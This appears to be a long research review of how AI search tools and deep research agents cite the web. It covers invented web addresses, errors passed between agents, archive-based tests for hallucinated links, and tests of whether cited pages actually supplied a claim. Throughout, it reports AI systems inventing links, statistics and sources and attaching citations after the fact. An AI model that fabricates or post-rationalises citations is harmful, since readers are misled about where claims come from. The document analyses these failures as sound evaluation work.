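A model that types a link to a page it has found must copy the address one token at a time, so longer addresses are more likely to contain an error, as are longer article numbers and quotations. If the model got one token in 10,000 wrong, about 0.4% of 40-token addresses would contain an error. For that share to reach 3%, the lower end of the range Rao and colleagues found for fabricated links, the model would have to get about one token in 1,300 wrong.

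Without constrained decoding, GopherCite often misquoted its sources, but it dates from 2022, and it is unclear whether current models make as many errors. Neither Rao and colleagues nor Strauss and colleagues measured how often models miscopy addresses, so miscopying remains a hypothesis for why models give invented links.

In a related explanation, Rao and colleagues suggest that a deep research agent may blend patterns from several retrieved pages into a plausible address that does not exist. For example, if a search returns `/collections/coins/4417` from a museum and `/research/roman-silver` from a university, the model might write the museum's domain followed by `/research/roman-silver`. The researchers present this as a conjecture and did not test it.

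A researcher with the search logs could test both ideas by comparing each failed link with the retrieved addresses. A miscopied link should differ from one of them in only a few characters, as when `/world/europe-48213097` becomes `/world/europe-48213079`. A blended link should combine the domain of one retrieved address with the path of another. A link from memory need not resemble any retrieved address, though some will, because the model can combine a retrieved domain with a path it has made up. The researcher would also have to ignore harmless differences, such as the tracking codes that websites add to addresses. Strauss and colleagues removed these codes before counting links.

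Long tasks may also lead a model to write links from memory, though this too is a hypothesis. OpenAI limits the model's input during web search to 128,000 tokens, even for models that otherwise accept more. If software removes early results to make room for later ones, the model can no longer copy their addresses and may try to reconstruct them.

### Links pass through notes and other agents

Deep research agents often divide the work among several models. A searcher summarises the retrieved pages, a researcher turns the summaries into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the notes into a report. At each handover, a model may rewrite the claims and their citations.

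Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced where errors arise in three open-source systems of this kind, using 20 research questions. For each sentence in the final report that its citations did not support, they started with the agent that wrote the report and checked whether the sentence followed from that agent's input and carried over the right citations. If it did, they moved back to the agent that had supplied the input, and continued until they found an error or reached an original web page. A language model made these judgements and agreed with human annotators on 76% of 50 test sentences.

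| System | Sentences supported by their citations | Errors that arose at the orchestrator |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's AI-Q | 58.7% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent | 28.5% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit | 7.1% | 100% |

In AI-Q, about 70% of the orchestrator's errors concerned citations. For example, it dropped a note's source or used information that had no source. The rest were claims that its input did not support. In TrajectoryKit, which uses a smaller model for every role, 95% of the errors in reports were unsupported claims. Its orchestrator often invented a statistic and cited a source that did not contain it.

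The method may overstate the orchestrator's share of errors because it searches backward from the end and stops at the first error it finds. If a researcher's note is already wrong and the orchestrator then drops its citation, the method counts only the orchestrator's error. When Hirsch and colleagues checked the agents separately, AI-Q's researcher made mistakes in 70.8% of the sampled sentences and its orchestrator in 30.9%, though many of the researcher's mistakes may never have reached the final report.

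In one example, AI-Q's search service summarised several articles about a new office of the United States Space Force. The summary included a claim that the office would feed tracking data into shared databases, which none of the articles mentioned. The researcher repeated the claim in its notes and cited the articles, and the orchestrator included both the claim and the links in the report. The reader saw working links to real articles that did not support the claim.

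Handovers clearly damage the connection between claims and sources. Hirsch and colleagues tested whether the notes were partly responsible by giving AI-Q's orchestrator the original extracts instead. The share of accurate citations rose from 87.6% to 94.1%, and the share of supported sentences rose from 64.5% to 69.7% on a larger set of 50 questions. The second gain is uncertain because both figures have a standard error of about four percentage points.

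None of this shows where fabricated links arise, because Hirsch and colleagues knew that such systems can invent addresses and removed every address missing from the retrieval log before scoring the reports. Handovers may also lead to links from memory. This is only a hypothesis, but the designs of the three systems suggest how it could happen.

AI-Q's orchestrator can request a numbered list of the addresses that the other agents have verified. In MS-Agent, the agents cite notes by a code, such as 02e74b, and the orchestrator has to replace each code with the address stored in the note. It sometimes failed to, and the final report cited codes that mean nothing to a reader. If an orchestrator made up a plausible address instead, the fabricated link would be harder to notice than a leftover code.

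TrajectoryKit's orchestrator maintains a draft with numbered citations and a section of sources. When the report is ready, software turns each number into a link, using the addresses in that section rather than its own record of the search. TrajectoryKit has no list of verified addresses, so if the orchestrator typed an address from memory, the software would still turn it into a clickable link.

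Taking many steps does not by itself make a system fabricate more links. Rao and colleagues tested ten systems, including two deep research agents. Google's agent had the highest rate of fabricated links of the ten, while OpenAI's had the third lowest.

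## How often do searching systems give links that never existed?

Most of the searching systems that researchers have tested appear to fabricate fewer than one link in ten, and some may fabricate almost none. Google's deep research agent did worse in the largest comparison. Two chatbots that journalists asked to find particular news articles also did worse, with broken links in more than half of their responses. All of these figures are rough because most researchers have no access to search logs and must infer whether a failed link was invented or led to a page that has since vanished. The usual test probably counts too many links as invented.

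### Two studies that seem to disagree

Wu and colleagues (2025, *Nature Communications*) used a program called SourceCheckup to test the sources in medical answers. In Rao and colleagues' summary of the results, models without web access gave valid links only 40 to 70% of the time, and Wu and colleagues concluded that models with retrieval avoid invented links. Rao and colleagues then tested ten systems with web search and classed between 3.0 and 13.3% of their links as fabricated.

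Stanford's AI institute, HAI, describes an earlier version of SourceCheckup, a program that generates medical questions like those people post on health forums and collects a model's answers and sources. It then splits each answer into single statements and uses a language model to check each statement against the sources. This checker agreed with the consensus of a group of doctors more often than the doctors agreed with one another. The researchers put 1,200 questions to five models, which gave more than 40,000 pairs of a statement and a source, and found that four of the five models hallucinated a significant proportion of their sources.

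Wu and colleagues also looked up the invalid links in the Wayback Machine. They found few archived copies and inferred that the models had invented the addresses. This inference is fairly safe, since 30 to 60% of the links had failed and dead pages alone could hardly account for so many.

Rao and colleagues used DRBench, an existing collection of 100 research questions in Chinese and English and the answers 23 systems gave to them. Their software extracted every web address from the text of the answers and requested each one. It recorded a failure if the site returned an error, the connection broke or the request timed out. It did not count error 403, which usually means a site is blocking automated visitors. The software then looked up each failed link in the Wayback Machine.

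| System | Links | Failed | Failed, archived copy | Failed, no archived copy ("hallucinated") |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 4.8% | 3.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 1,735 | 8.5% | 5.2% | 3.2% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 6.6% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 2,433 | 5.4% | 0.8% | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 1.1% | 4.8% |
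| GPT-4.1 | 336 | 5.4% | 0.0% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 296 | 7.4% | 0.0% | 7.4% |
| GPT-4o mini search preview | 402 | 8.7% | 0.0% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 387 | 8.8% | 0.0% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 5.2% | 13.3% |

These ten systems gave 23,269 links. The 53,090 in the paper's abstract seems to be the total for all 23 systems in DRBench, 13 of which the researchers left out of the analysis.

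Both studies found that searching helps a lot. Even Google's agent, the worst of the ten systems, had a failure rate of 18.5%, compared with at least 30% for the models without web access in Wu and colleagues' test. This comparison is rough because the questions differed. The studies differ on whether searching eliminates fabrication. The evidence from the ten systems is broader, because SourceCheckup covered only medicine and no deep research agents, but it depends heavily on the archive test.

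### Google's agent and OpenAI's agent

The largest contrast in the table is between the two deep research agents. Google's gave 113 links per report on average and OpenAI's gave 41. At the rates in the last column, Google's reports would contain about 15 apparently fabricated links each on average, and OpenAI's would contain one or two.

Rao and colleagues concluded that deep research agents fabricate links at higher rates, because the pooled rate was 10.7% for the two agents and 4.8% for the eight other systems. However, 73% of the agents' pooled links came from Google's agent, so the 10.7% mostly reflects that product. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, below the average for the eight simpler systems.

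Google's agent strongly affects the overall average because it accounts for nearly half of the 23,269 links and about three quarters of those without an archived copy. About 8.7% of all links have no archived copy, but the share falls to 4.3% when Google's agent is excluded.

The researchers give 95% confidence intervals of 12.7 to 13.9% for Google's agent and 3.0 to 4.1% for OpenAI's. We would expect intervals of this width if each link worked or failed independently. But all 11,309 of Google's links come from answers to the same 100 questions, and one bad report can contain dozens of bad links, so the true uncertainty is probably larger, though not nearly large enough to eliminate the gap of ten percentage points between the two agents.

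### Real pages that the archive missed

Because the Wayback Machine has gaps, the test counts some real dead pages as hallucinated.

The size of this error depends on the archive's coverage. Let $n$ be the share of links that fail, $a$ the share that fail and have an archived copy, and $c$ the share of real dead pages that the archive holds. The archived failures are then only a fraction $c$ of all the dead pages, so the dead pages make up $a/c$ of the links, and the rest of the failures are fabricated:

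$$f=n-\frac{a}{c}$$

If the archive held every dead page, $c$ would be 1 and the formula would give the rate in the table.

OpenAI's deep research agent gave 4,121 links. About 416 of them failed, and the archive had copies of 272 of those. If the archive holds 80% of real dead pages, the 272 copies represent 340 real dead pages, which leaves about 76 fabricated links. That is just under 2% of all the links, or roughly half of the 3.5% in the table.

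The four OpenAI models without any archived failures stay the same under this correction, since $a$ is zero. For the other six systems, the effect varies:

| System | Rate in the table | Rate if the archive holds 80% of dead pages | Coverage at which no link would be fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 3.0% | 1.8% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with search | 3.2% | 2.0% | 61% |
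| OpenAI deep research | 3.5% | 1.9% | 65% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash with search | 4.6% | 4.4% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 4.8% | 4.5% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 13.3% | 12.0% | 28% |

The last column comes from setting $f$ to zero. If the archive had copies of only 65% of the dead pages that OpenAI's agent cited, dead pages would account for all of the agent's failed links, and it would have invented none of them.

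The figure of 80% is only an illustration, and the real coverage may be lower. Among the links that searches had returned to ChatGPT, Amani and colleagues counted 2,566 dead ones, and the archive test marked another 3,190 as hallucinated. Taken together, these counts suggest that the archive had copies of only about 45% of the failed links that ChatGPT had not invented. (The count includes any faulty addresses from the search index, since the model did not invent those either.)

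At 45% coverage, the formula gives a negative rate for OpenAI's agent and both Claude models, so the archive must have held more than 45% of the dead pages those systems cited. The result also leaves little evidence that the three systems at the top of the table invented links. At the same coverage, Google's agent would still have a rate of about 7%.

The correction assumes that archive coverage is the same for every system, which it probably isn't. Earlier studies that Rao and colleagues cite found that coverage varies with a page's domain and language. A system that cites many obscure, recent or Chinese pages will therefore appear to fabricate more. An agent that gives 113 links per report may well have to cite more obscure pages than one that gives 41, so differences in coverage could explain some of the gap between the two agents. To explain all of it, the archive would have to hold 65%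 of the dead pages that one agent cited and only 28% of those that the other cited.

### Why the rates are not lower bounds

Rao and colleagues call their rates conservative lower bounds, meaning that the true rates should be at least as high. Their own explanation doesn't fully support this, because they write that real pages can be missing from the archive, which makes the test overcount hallucinated links and raises the reported rates.

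Their other main reason is that they excluded links that returned error 403, some of which might have been fabricated. But to check how many such pages were really missing, they took 600 links with unclear status from a second dataset and opened them in an ordinary browser. Of the 383 that had returned error 403, 99.7% were live or were behind a paywall or block on a working site. Excluding such links therefore hides very few fabricated ones.

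The same check revealed errors in the opposite direction. Error 429 means that a visitor has sent too many requests, and 99.1% of the links that had returned it were live. Among links where the connection had failed, 52.3% were live or blocked. In the test of the ten systems, both kinds of error counted as a failed link, so a live page that briefly refused the connection would have been classified as hallucinated if the archive had no copy of it. The researchers made an exception for Reddit, which often returns error 429 to automated visitors. The tool they later built to repair links checks the archive only after error 404, "not found", a stricter rule that they note reduces false alarms.

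The check can also miss fabricated links. Some sites respond to any address with the code for success, then show an error message on the page or send the visitor to the home page. Software that reads only the code will treat an invented address on such a site as live. Without knowing how common this is, we can't tell whether the true rates are higher or lower than those in the table. Missing snapshots, which make the reported rates too high, are probably the largest of these errors for the systems that had many archived failures.

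### Four OpenAI models with no archived failures

Rao and colleagues suspect that GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and their smaller versions wrote their failed links without using the search results, because the archive had no copy of any of those links. The complete lack of archived copies must have a systematic cause, but that cause isn't necessarily invention.

Tracking tags are one possible reason that a link to a real page gets counted as hallucinated. OpenAI's search software can add `?utm_source=openai` to the end of the addresses it attaches to an answer, so that a website's owner can see where visitors came from. Most sites ignore the tag and open the page normally, but an archive may treat the tagged address as a different one. Suppose the Wayback Machine has a snapshot of a museum page at `/collections/coins/4417`, and the museum then deletes the page. Software that looks up `/collections/coins/4417?utm_source=openai`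 may find no snapshot, because the archive never saved that exact address. The link would then count as hallucinated, as would every other dead link with a tag.

This would produce exactly the pattern in the table. If the addresses in the reports from OpenAI's deep research agent had no tags, it would also explain why that agent's results are so different, with archived copies of about two thirds of its failed links. The explanation depends on whether the DRBench answers contain the tags and how the archive's lookup handles them. Removing any tags and repeating the lookup would settle the question. So would looking up the links that worked, because many of those pages should have snapshots, and if the archive found none, the fault would be in the lookup.

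Temporary redirects could cause the same error. If a search service gives out short-lived addresses that forward to the real page, those addresses eventually stop working, and the archive is unlikely to have saved them. Errors can also come from the software that extracts links. If it collects everything after "https://", it may include a closing bracket or a Chinese full stop that follows the address in the text, producing an address that never existed but that the model didn't write.

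Some evidence suggests that these OpenAI models took their links from searches. According to Agent Ecosystem Testing's *Key Findings for OpenAI Web Search, ChatGPT-interpreted*, a developer's notes on testing the tool, GPT-4o mini search preview always searches before it answers, so a skipped search is an unlikely cause for that model. In *Web Search API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that an answer contained an internal code in place of a citation, a fault that leaves the reader with no link rather than a false one. The code seemed to refer to a numbered search result. If so, the model cites a result by its code and software fills in the address, much as in a system with a known corpus.

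Strauss and colleagues could not find 7% of GPT-4o's links in the search logs, which suggests that these models write some addresses from memory. But in Amani and colleagues' ChatGPT data, only about 11% of such links failed. If the same share applied to GPT-4o, these failures would make up about 0.8% of all its links (11% of 7%), far below the 8.8% in the table. This calculation is rough because the two datasets cover different models and users, but it suggests that invention explains only part of the 8.8%.

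Between 5.4 and 8.8% of these four models' links failed, similar to the 5.4 to 8.5% for the Gemini and Claude models with search. If about 35 to 38% of the four models' failed links were fabricated, as the archive test found for Claude and for OpenAI's agent, roughly 2 to 3% of all their links would be fabricated.

For three of the systems that Rao and colleagues left out, including Nvidia's AI-Q, the test classed 100% of the links as hallucinated. They took this as a sign that the systems had not really searched the web. But when Hirsch and colleagues traced errors through AI-Q, it retrieved real articles and linked to them. AI-Q may have run in a different configuration for DRBench, but a fault in the data or the extraction seems more likely than a research system inventing every link. A smaller fault of the same kind could affect any of the ten systems that Rao and colleagues kept.

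### How often search results fail

Rao and colleagues also tested 168,021 links from three newer models on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by experts in 32 fields. Their software took these links from the lists of sources that each company's search tool returns, not from the models' answers. The results therefore show how many broken links a search tool passes to a model, but little about the links the model writes itself.

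| Model | Links | Links per question | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22,878 | 10.7 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 83,736 | 46.4 | 8.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 61,407 | 28.3 | 9.4% |

GPT-5.1's failure rate depends on its Reddit links, which made up 18% of the total. The researchers counted all of these as live after checking some by hand. Excluding Reddit links, the failure rate is 10.4%.

These figures provide a baseline that the first dataset lacks. If 4 to 10% of the links from a search tool fail anyway, a system could have a failure rate in that range without inventing any links. All eight simpler systems in DRBench fall within it, and OpenAI's deep research agent, at 10.1%, is at its upper end. Google's agent, at 18.5%, is well above it. The comparison is loose because the two datasets used different questions and mostly different models, but it supports the same conclusion as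 the correction for archive coverage. There is good evidence that Google's agent produced many links that no search had returned, and much weaker evidence that the other systems did.

The failure rate also varied by field, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the widest range, from 4.0% in mathematics to 17.4% in medicine. Rao and colleagues suggest that medical links fail more often because health organisations frequently update, move or remove pages. That explanation fits links taken from search results, where a broken link usually points to a page that once existed. But the search tools also differ, since only 5.3% of Gemini's medical links failed.

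Asking for more medical sources can therefore bring in more broken links, even if the model invents none. Of the three models in the table, the one with the shortest lists of links had the lowest failure rate.

### When the user asks for one particular page

Searching systems give links that never existed much more often when a question requires them to cite a particular page. The Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested eight AI search tools with questions of this kind in February 2025, and Columbia Journalism Review reported the results in *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

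The researchers chose 20 news publishers and ten articles from each. They gave every tool an excerpt from each article and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address, for a total of 1,600 queries. They used only excerpts for which an ordinary Google search returned the original article in the first three results. They checked every response by hand.

The tools answered more than 60% of the queries incorrectly overall, with error rates ranging from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. More than half of the responses from Gemini and Grok 3 contained a fabricated or broken link that led to an error page, including 154 of Grok 3's 200 responses (77%). The other tools gave such links far less often.

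The Tow Center counted fabricated and dead links together, so the share of fabricated ones is uncertain, but it is probably high. The articles were easy to find with Google, so a correct link would normally have worked. A tool could have given a dead link only by citing a different article that had since been removed, or an old address for the right one. In many cases Grok correctly identified the article but linked to an address that did not exist, as one would expect if the model had the headline and publisher but not the arbitrary part of the address.

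The systems rarely expressed doubt or declined to answer, except Microsoft's Copilot, which declined more questions than it answered. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles, but it expressed doubt in only 15 of its responses and never declined to answer. Grok 2 often linked to the publisher's home page. Such a link passes any check that the page exists, but it doesn't help a reader find the article.

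Some publishers had blocked the tools' crawlers, the programs that collect pages for a search index, so a blocked tool may have been unable to find the article by searching. However, 10 of the 20 publishers allowed Google's crawler for Gemini, and Gemini gave only one completely correct response in the whole test. The Tow Center had expected tools to report when they could not find an article.

These percentages are not directly comparable with those from DRBench. A system that writes a report can build it around the pages its search found, and one bad link may appear among a hundred good ones. In the Tow Center's test, each response needed one specific address, so when a search failed, the model had to either report the failure or guess the address. The Tow Center also ran each query only once and notes that a repeat would probably have produced different answers.

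In a test in Québec, researchers asked several chatbots each day to list the province's five most important news events, with direct links to articles. Digital Trends reports that across 839 responses, the chatbots regularly cited imaginary sources or gave broken or incomplete addresses. Gemini attributed a false story about a school bus drivers' strike to a news outlet that did not exist. Here the model invented the whole website, which is less common than inventing a page on a real one and easier for readers to notice.

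### Four paid chatbots in 2026

In a study from August 2026, Just Facts, a group that publishes research on American public policy, tested more recent models: the paid versions of ChatGPT 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.3 and Claude Opus 4.7. The group's president, James Agresti, describes the study in Issues & Insights' *Artificial Ignorance* (2026). Just Facts gave each chatbot 100 multiple-choice questions on contested political subjects, such as whether the United States spends more per school pupil than any other nation, and told it to list the addresses of its sources.

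The chatbots gave 419 sources. Just Facts sorted them as follows:

| Result | Sources |
|---|---|
| Page missing, no trace in the Internet Archive or Google | 86 |
| Page missing, but evidence that it once existed | 18 |
| Page does not answer the question | 77 |
| Page has nothing to do with the subject | 18 |
| Page states the opposite of the answer | 15 |
| Page is false, in Just Facts' judgement | 13 |
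| Page exists and is valid | 192 |

About a quarter of the sources (104) led to pages that did not exist, and 20.5% of the sources (86) had apparently never existed. The archive correction changes the second figure less than it does for OpenAI's agent. If the archive and Google together revealed 80% of real dead pages, the rate would fall to 19.5%. If they revealed only 45%, it would still be about 15%.

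Searching for traces in two places should also catch more real pages than checking the Wayback Machine alone. Just Facts has its own position in these debates, and some of the other categories depend on its judgement, but whether a page exists does not. It wrote its analysis plan before the test and published its data.

The main difficulty is that the article does not say whether the chatbots had search switched on. All four products can search, but none of them has to. ChatGPT and Grok mentioned Just Facts in the text they displayed while working on the answers. A search could have returned the group's pages, but the name could also have come from their training data. Just Facts supplied the questions in a spreadsheet, and a chatbot that receives 100 questions at once would need many searches to find a source for each, so the chatbots may have filled in the addresses from memory, which takes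 far less work.

When given the spreadsheet, Gemini also made up questions and answered them, and it did not say that it could not see the file's contents until after five queries. Its sources may therefore reflect a failed upload more than a failed search.

The share of missing pages, 24.8%, lies between the 5 to 18% that failed in DRBench and the 30 to 60% that failed for Wu and colleagues' models without web access. The chatbots may have searched for some questions and not for others, or they may be newer models that did not search at all but have memorized more addresses than older ones. The study shows that paid chatbots released in 2026 can still give many fabricated links, but its figure can't be used as a fabrication rate for systems that search.

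### Links in everyday conversations

People seldom ask a chatbot for 100 sources at once or for the address of a particular newspaper article, so fabrication is probably less common in ordinary use. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, about 1,000 of the links that ChatGPT cited, or about 0.6% of all its links, did not work and had not come from a search. Some of these may be real pages that have disappeared, so the fabrication rate could be lower than this.

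In the same data, the archive test wrongly marked more than three retrieved links as hallucinated for every link that ChatGPT could have invented. The test can mislead this way when nearly all links come from searches, because even if only a small share of them lead to dead, unarchived pages, these can outnumber the fabricated links.

beSpacific's *New Study* summarises a test by Ahrefs, which sells tools for analysing search traffic. Without using an archive, Ahrefs checked 16 million different addresses cited by ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and three other assistants, and counted how many returned a 404 error. ChatGPT had the highest rate, 2.38%, compared with a baseline of 0.84%. If the pages that ChatGPT retrieved returned this error at the baseline rate, the remaining 1.5% of its links would be fabricated.

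That subtraction assumes that the assistant's search index contains no more old pages than the one behind the baseline, which may not be true. It also leaves out links that fail with something other than a 404 error. Even so, the result is of the same order of magnitude as the 0.6% from the search records and the corrected 1.9% for OpenAI's deep research agent.

Ahrefs found a lower rate among the ChatGPT links that users clicked, 1.01% of which led to a missing page, compared with a baseline of 0.15%. Counting clicks gives more weight to popular pages, whose addresses models are more likely to reproduce correctly. Someone who mainly follows links to well-known sites will therefore see fewer fabricated links than someone who checks every source in a report on a narrow subject.

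## If the link is real, did the answer come from it?

Suppose a user asks when the Eiffel Tower opened. The software retrieves a visitor guide that gives the year as 1889, and the model answers "1889", citing the guide. The link works and the page supports the claim. But the year must appear in the training text thousands of times, so the model could have written the same answer without the guide. To find out whether it used the guide, we could change the year in the retrieved text to 1892 and ask again. If the model now answers "1892", it is taking the year from the page. If it still answers "1889" and cites the guide, it is taking the year from memory, and its citation is post-rationalised.

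Reading the page settles support, but not origin. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, require both for what they call a faithful citation: the document must be in the retrieved set, support the statement, and have had a causal effect on it. (Other researchers use "faithful" for support alone, so the word is a poor guide to what a study measured.)

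### How often the cited page supports the claim

The first AI search engines often made claims that their citations didn't fully support. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang had human evaluators check answers from Bing Chat, NeevaAI, Perplexity and YouChat. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

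Onweller and colleagues ran a similar check on 14 newer models, which searched the web and wrote reports with citations. A program paired each sentence with its citation and applied a citation at the end of a passage to the earlier uncited sentences too. Software then tested whether the cited page opened. A language model read up to 5,000 characters of the page to judge whether it was on topic, and also judged whether the page supported the specific facts. A citation failed the factual check if the page contradicted the facts, omitted them or left the language model uncertain.

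| Model | Link works | Relevant content | Fact check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.2% | 89.8% | 58.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Codex | 96.9% | 91.9% | 54.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.9% | 88.3% | 51.8% |
| Pixtral Large | 100.0% | 64.9% | 51.4% |
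| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 94.7% | 82.9% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 80.8% | 60.6% | 34.3% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

The last column, which Onweller and colleagues call factual accuracy, measures whether the cited page supports the claim, so a true claim fails if the page doesn't contain it. The scores may also be somewhat too low because the program can wrongly apply a citation to an earlier sentence.

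The paper describes 130 research questions, but each model probably received only 30, since the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report is always a multiple of one thirtieth. Pixtral Large produced cited reports for 16.7% of its questions, so its scores would come from just five reports.

### Why a relevant page often fails to support the claim

A search engine ranks pages by how well they match the query, so even a carelessly chosen citation is usually relevant. But the page supports the model's sentence only if it backs every detail. If a sentence contains three facts and the page backs each independently with a probability of 0.85, it backs all three only 61% of the time ($0.85^3\approx0.61$).

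The model may also have received very little of the page. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B*, Chaganti (2026) varied how much of each source a four-billion-parameter model received, from 400 to 1,500 characters. The model ran on a laptop and wrote cited briefs on 63 research questions. When the software retrieved the sources, the share of cited claims that were supported rose from 45% at the shortest length to 58% at the longest.

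Chaganti then replaced the retrieved sources with the right ones, meaning the papers cited in a real article on the question. Support was 37% with 400-character extracts and again 58% with 1,500-character extracts, so at the longer length better sources did not make the model's claims better supported. The briefs did cite more of the relevant literature, about 60% of the right papers instead of 40%. These results cover one small model and short extracts, and Chaganti cites earlier work in which longer extracts made citations worse.

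When a model reads more sources, its citations can also become less likely to support its claims. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's score on the fact check fell from 78.6% to 16.7%, and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80.0% to 57.9%. More than 92% of the citations still passed the other two checks at every setting. The researchers suspect overload, since a model with many passages in its input has more chances to credit a fact to the wrong passage.

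The starting scores of 78.6% and 80.0% may rest on very few citations, since 11 out of 14 and 4 out of 5 would produce them. But GPT-5.4's fact-check score also fell, from 45.9% at 10 calls to 16.7% at 150. At those two settings, 99.0% and 99.2% of its citations passed the relevance check, which requires about 100 citations or more.

### Moving an answer into another passage

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalised citations in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. They gave it questions from Natural Questions, each with five Wikipedia passages. The model first wrote an answer without citations and then a version with them, so, like GopherCite, it made its claim before it chose the evidence.

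The test had four steps:

1. The model answers a question and cites a passage for a few words, such as "Emperor penguin".
2. The researchers add those words to the end of a different passage, without any context that would make them evidence.
3. The model answers the question again with the altered passage in its input.
4. If the model repeats the words, the researchers check whether it now cites the altered passage for them.

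The model repeated the words in 63 to 70% of cases. How often it then cited the altered passage depended on which passage the researchers had chosen:

| Passage that received the words | Model cited it |
|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% |
| A relevant passage that the model had not cited | 57% |
| A passage that the model had cited for something else | 55% |

The abstract reports that "up to 57%" of citations lack faithfulness. That figure comes from the middle row and is the share of deliberately altered passages that fooled the model. It is not the share of citations in ordinary answers that are post-rationalised.

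The test also shows more about how the model chooses citations than about where its answers come from. The passage that originally backed the answer could still be in the input, so the model may have read the answer there and also cited the altered passage because it contained the same words. That citation is partly understandable, because "Emperor penguin" at the end of a passage about penguins looks a little like evidence.

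### Changing the answer in every passage

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) tested more directly where claims came from, much as in the Eiffel Tower example. It counts a claim as parametric, or from memory, if the model gives the same value after someone edits the passages to give a different one.

Their software looks for a number, often a year, that appears in the answer and the passages but not in the question. It replaces that number with a false one throughout the passages, including their titles, and the model answers again. The researchers count the claim as coming from the passages if the model gives the false number, and from memory if it gives the original. They discard cases where the new answer contains neither number, and most cases where it contains both.

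For example, they changed the year of the film *Smokey and the Bandit* to 1952 in the passages, but the model still wrote 1977 and cited three of them. When they changed the year of the first iPhone to 1967, the model wrote that Apple had released it on 29 June 1967. The iPhone answer is wrong, but its citation correctly identifies the source of the year.

They ran the test on six models, with five retrieved passages per question. The 800 questions came from ASQA, a set of factual questions that call for longer answers.

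| Model | Decided cases | From memory |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 498 | 1.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 446 | 15.7% |

Larger Qwen models generally answered from memory more often, perhaps because they had memorised more. Model family mattered at least as much, since Llama's rate was nearly twice that of the Qwen model closest to it in size. Among models with at least 3 billion parameters, the four that answered from memory most often gave citations for 89 to 100% of their claims from memory. Claims from the retrieved passages had citations about as often, so the presence of a citation doesn't indicate whether a claim came from memory or from the passages.

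The rates depend on how far the false year is from the true one, a gap of 18 to 40 years in the table. When the gap was 2 to 5 years, the rate fell to 4.6% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and 8.5% for the 14-billion one. When it was 120 to 200 years, the rates rose to 16.3% and 17.6%. A model that rejects an impossible date is arguably behaving well, so Abbas and colleagues regard the smallest gap as the closest approximation to a test of where the answer came from. Adding four worked examples to the prompt raised the 7-billion model's rate from 5.4% to 12.6%.

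All of these figures are well below 57%, and Abbas and colleagues give several reasons. Wallat and colleagues looked for citations to passages that offered no evidence, while the newer test looks for answers that don't depend on the passages. The 57% also came from a condition designed to provoke the error.

Abbas and colleagues at first overestimated how often models answer from memory. Their original software changed the number in the text of each passage but not in its title. A model could still take the year 2016 from the title "2016 Summer Olympics", and the test wrongly counted that answer as memory. After they fixed this, the rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama.

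This correction doesn't apply to the older experiment, which added words to passages without replacing any. But the new results do mean that 57% can't be read as a typical rate for these models. It is still unknown how often large commercial models answer from memory and then cite a page. Command R+ is more than seven times the size of the largest model in the new test, and within the Qwen family the rate rose with size.

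### When the page and the memory agree

The editing test creates a conflict between the passages and the model's memory that doesn't normally arise. Abbas and colleagues also gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model the questions without any passages, and it could produce the original value for 220 of the claims. When given the edited passages, it still followed them for 191 of those 220.

With the real passages, memory and text would have agreed on those 191 claims, and either alone could have produced the answer, so such a claim may not have a single origin. The test attributes it to the passages because the model follows them when the two disagree. The measured rates therefore show how often the model follows memory over conflicting text, and memory may contribute to many more answers than that.

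For the same reason, detecting where a claim came from is hard without editing anything. Abbas and colleagues compared ten methods of telling whether a claim came from the passages or from memory, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The best methods, which compared the model's predictions with and without the passages at the exact place where the disputed number appears, averaged about 0.79. But a small difference mainly shows that the model already had the answer in memory, not whether it used that memory. Even at the best setting for any model, only 45% of the flagged claims came from memory.

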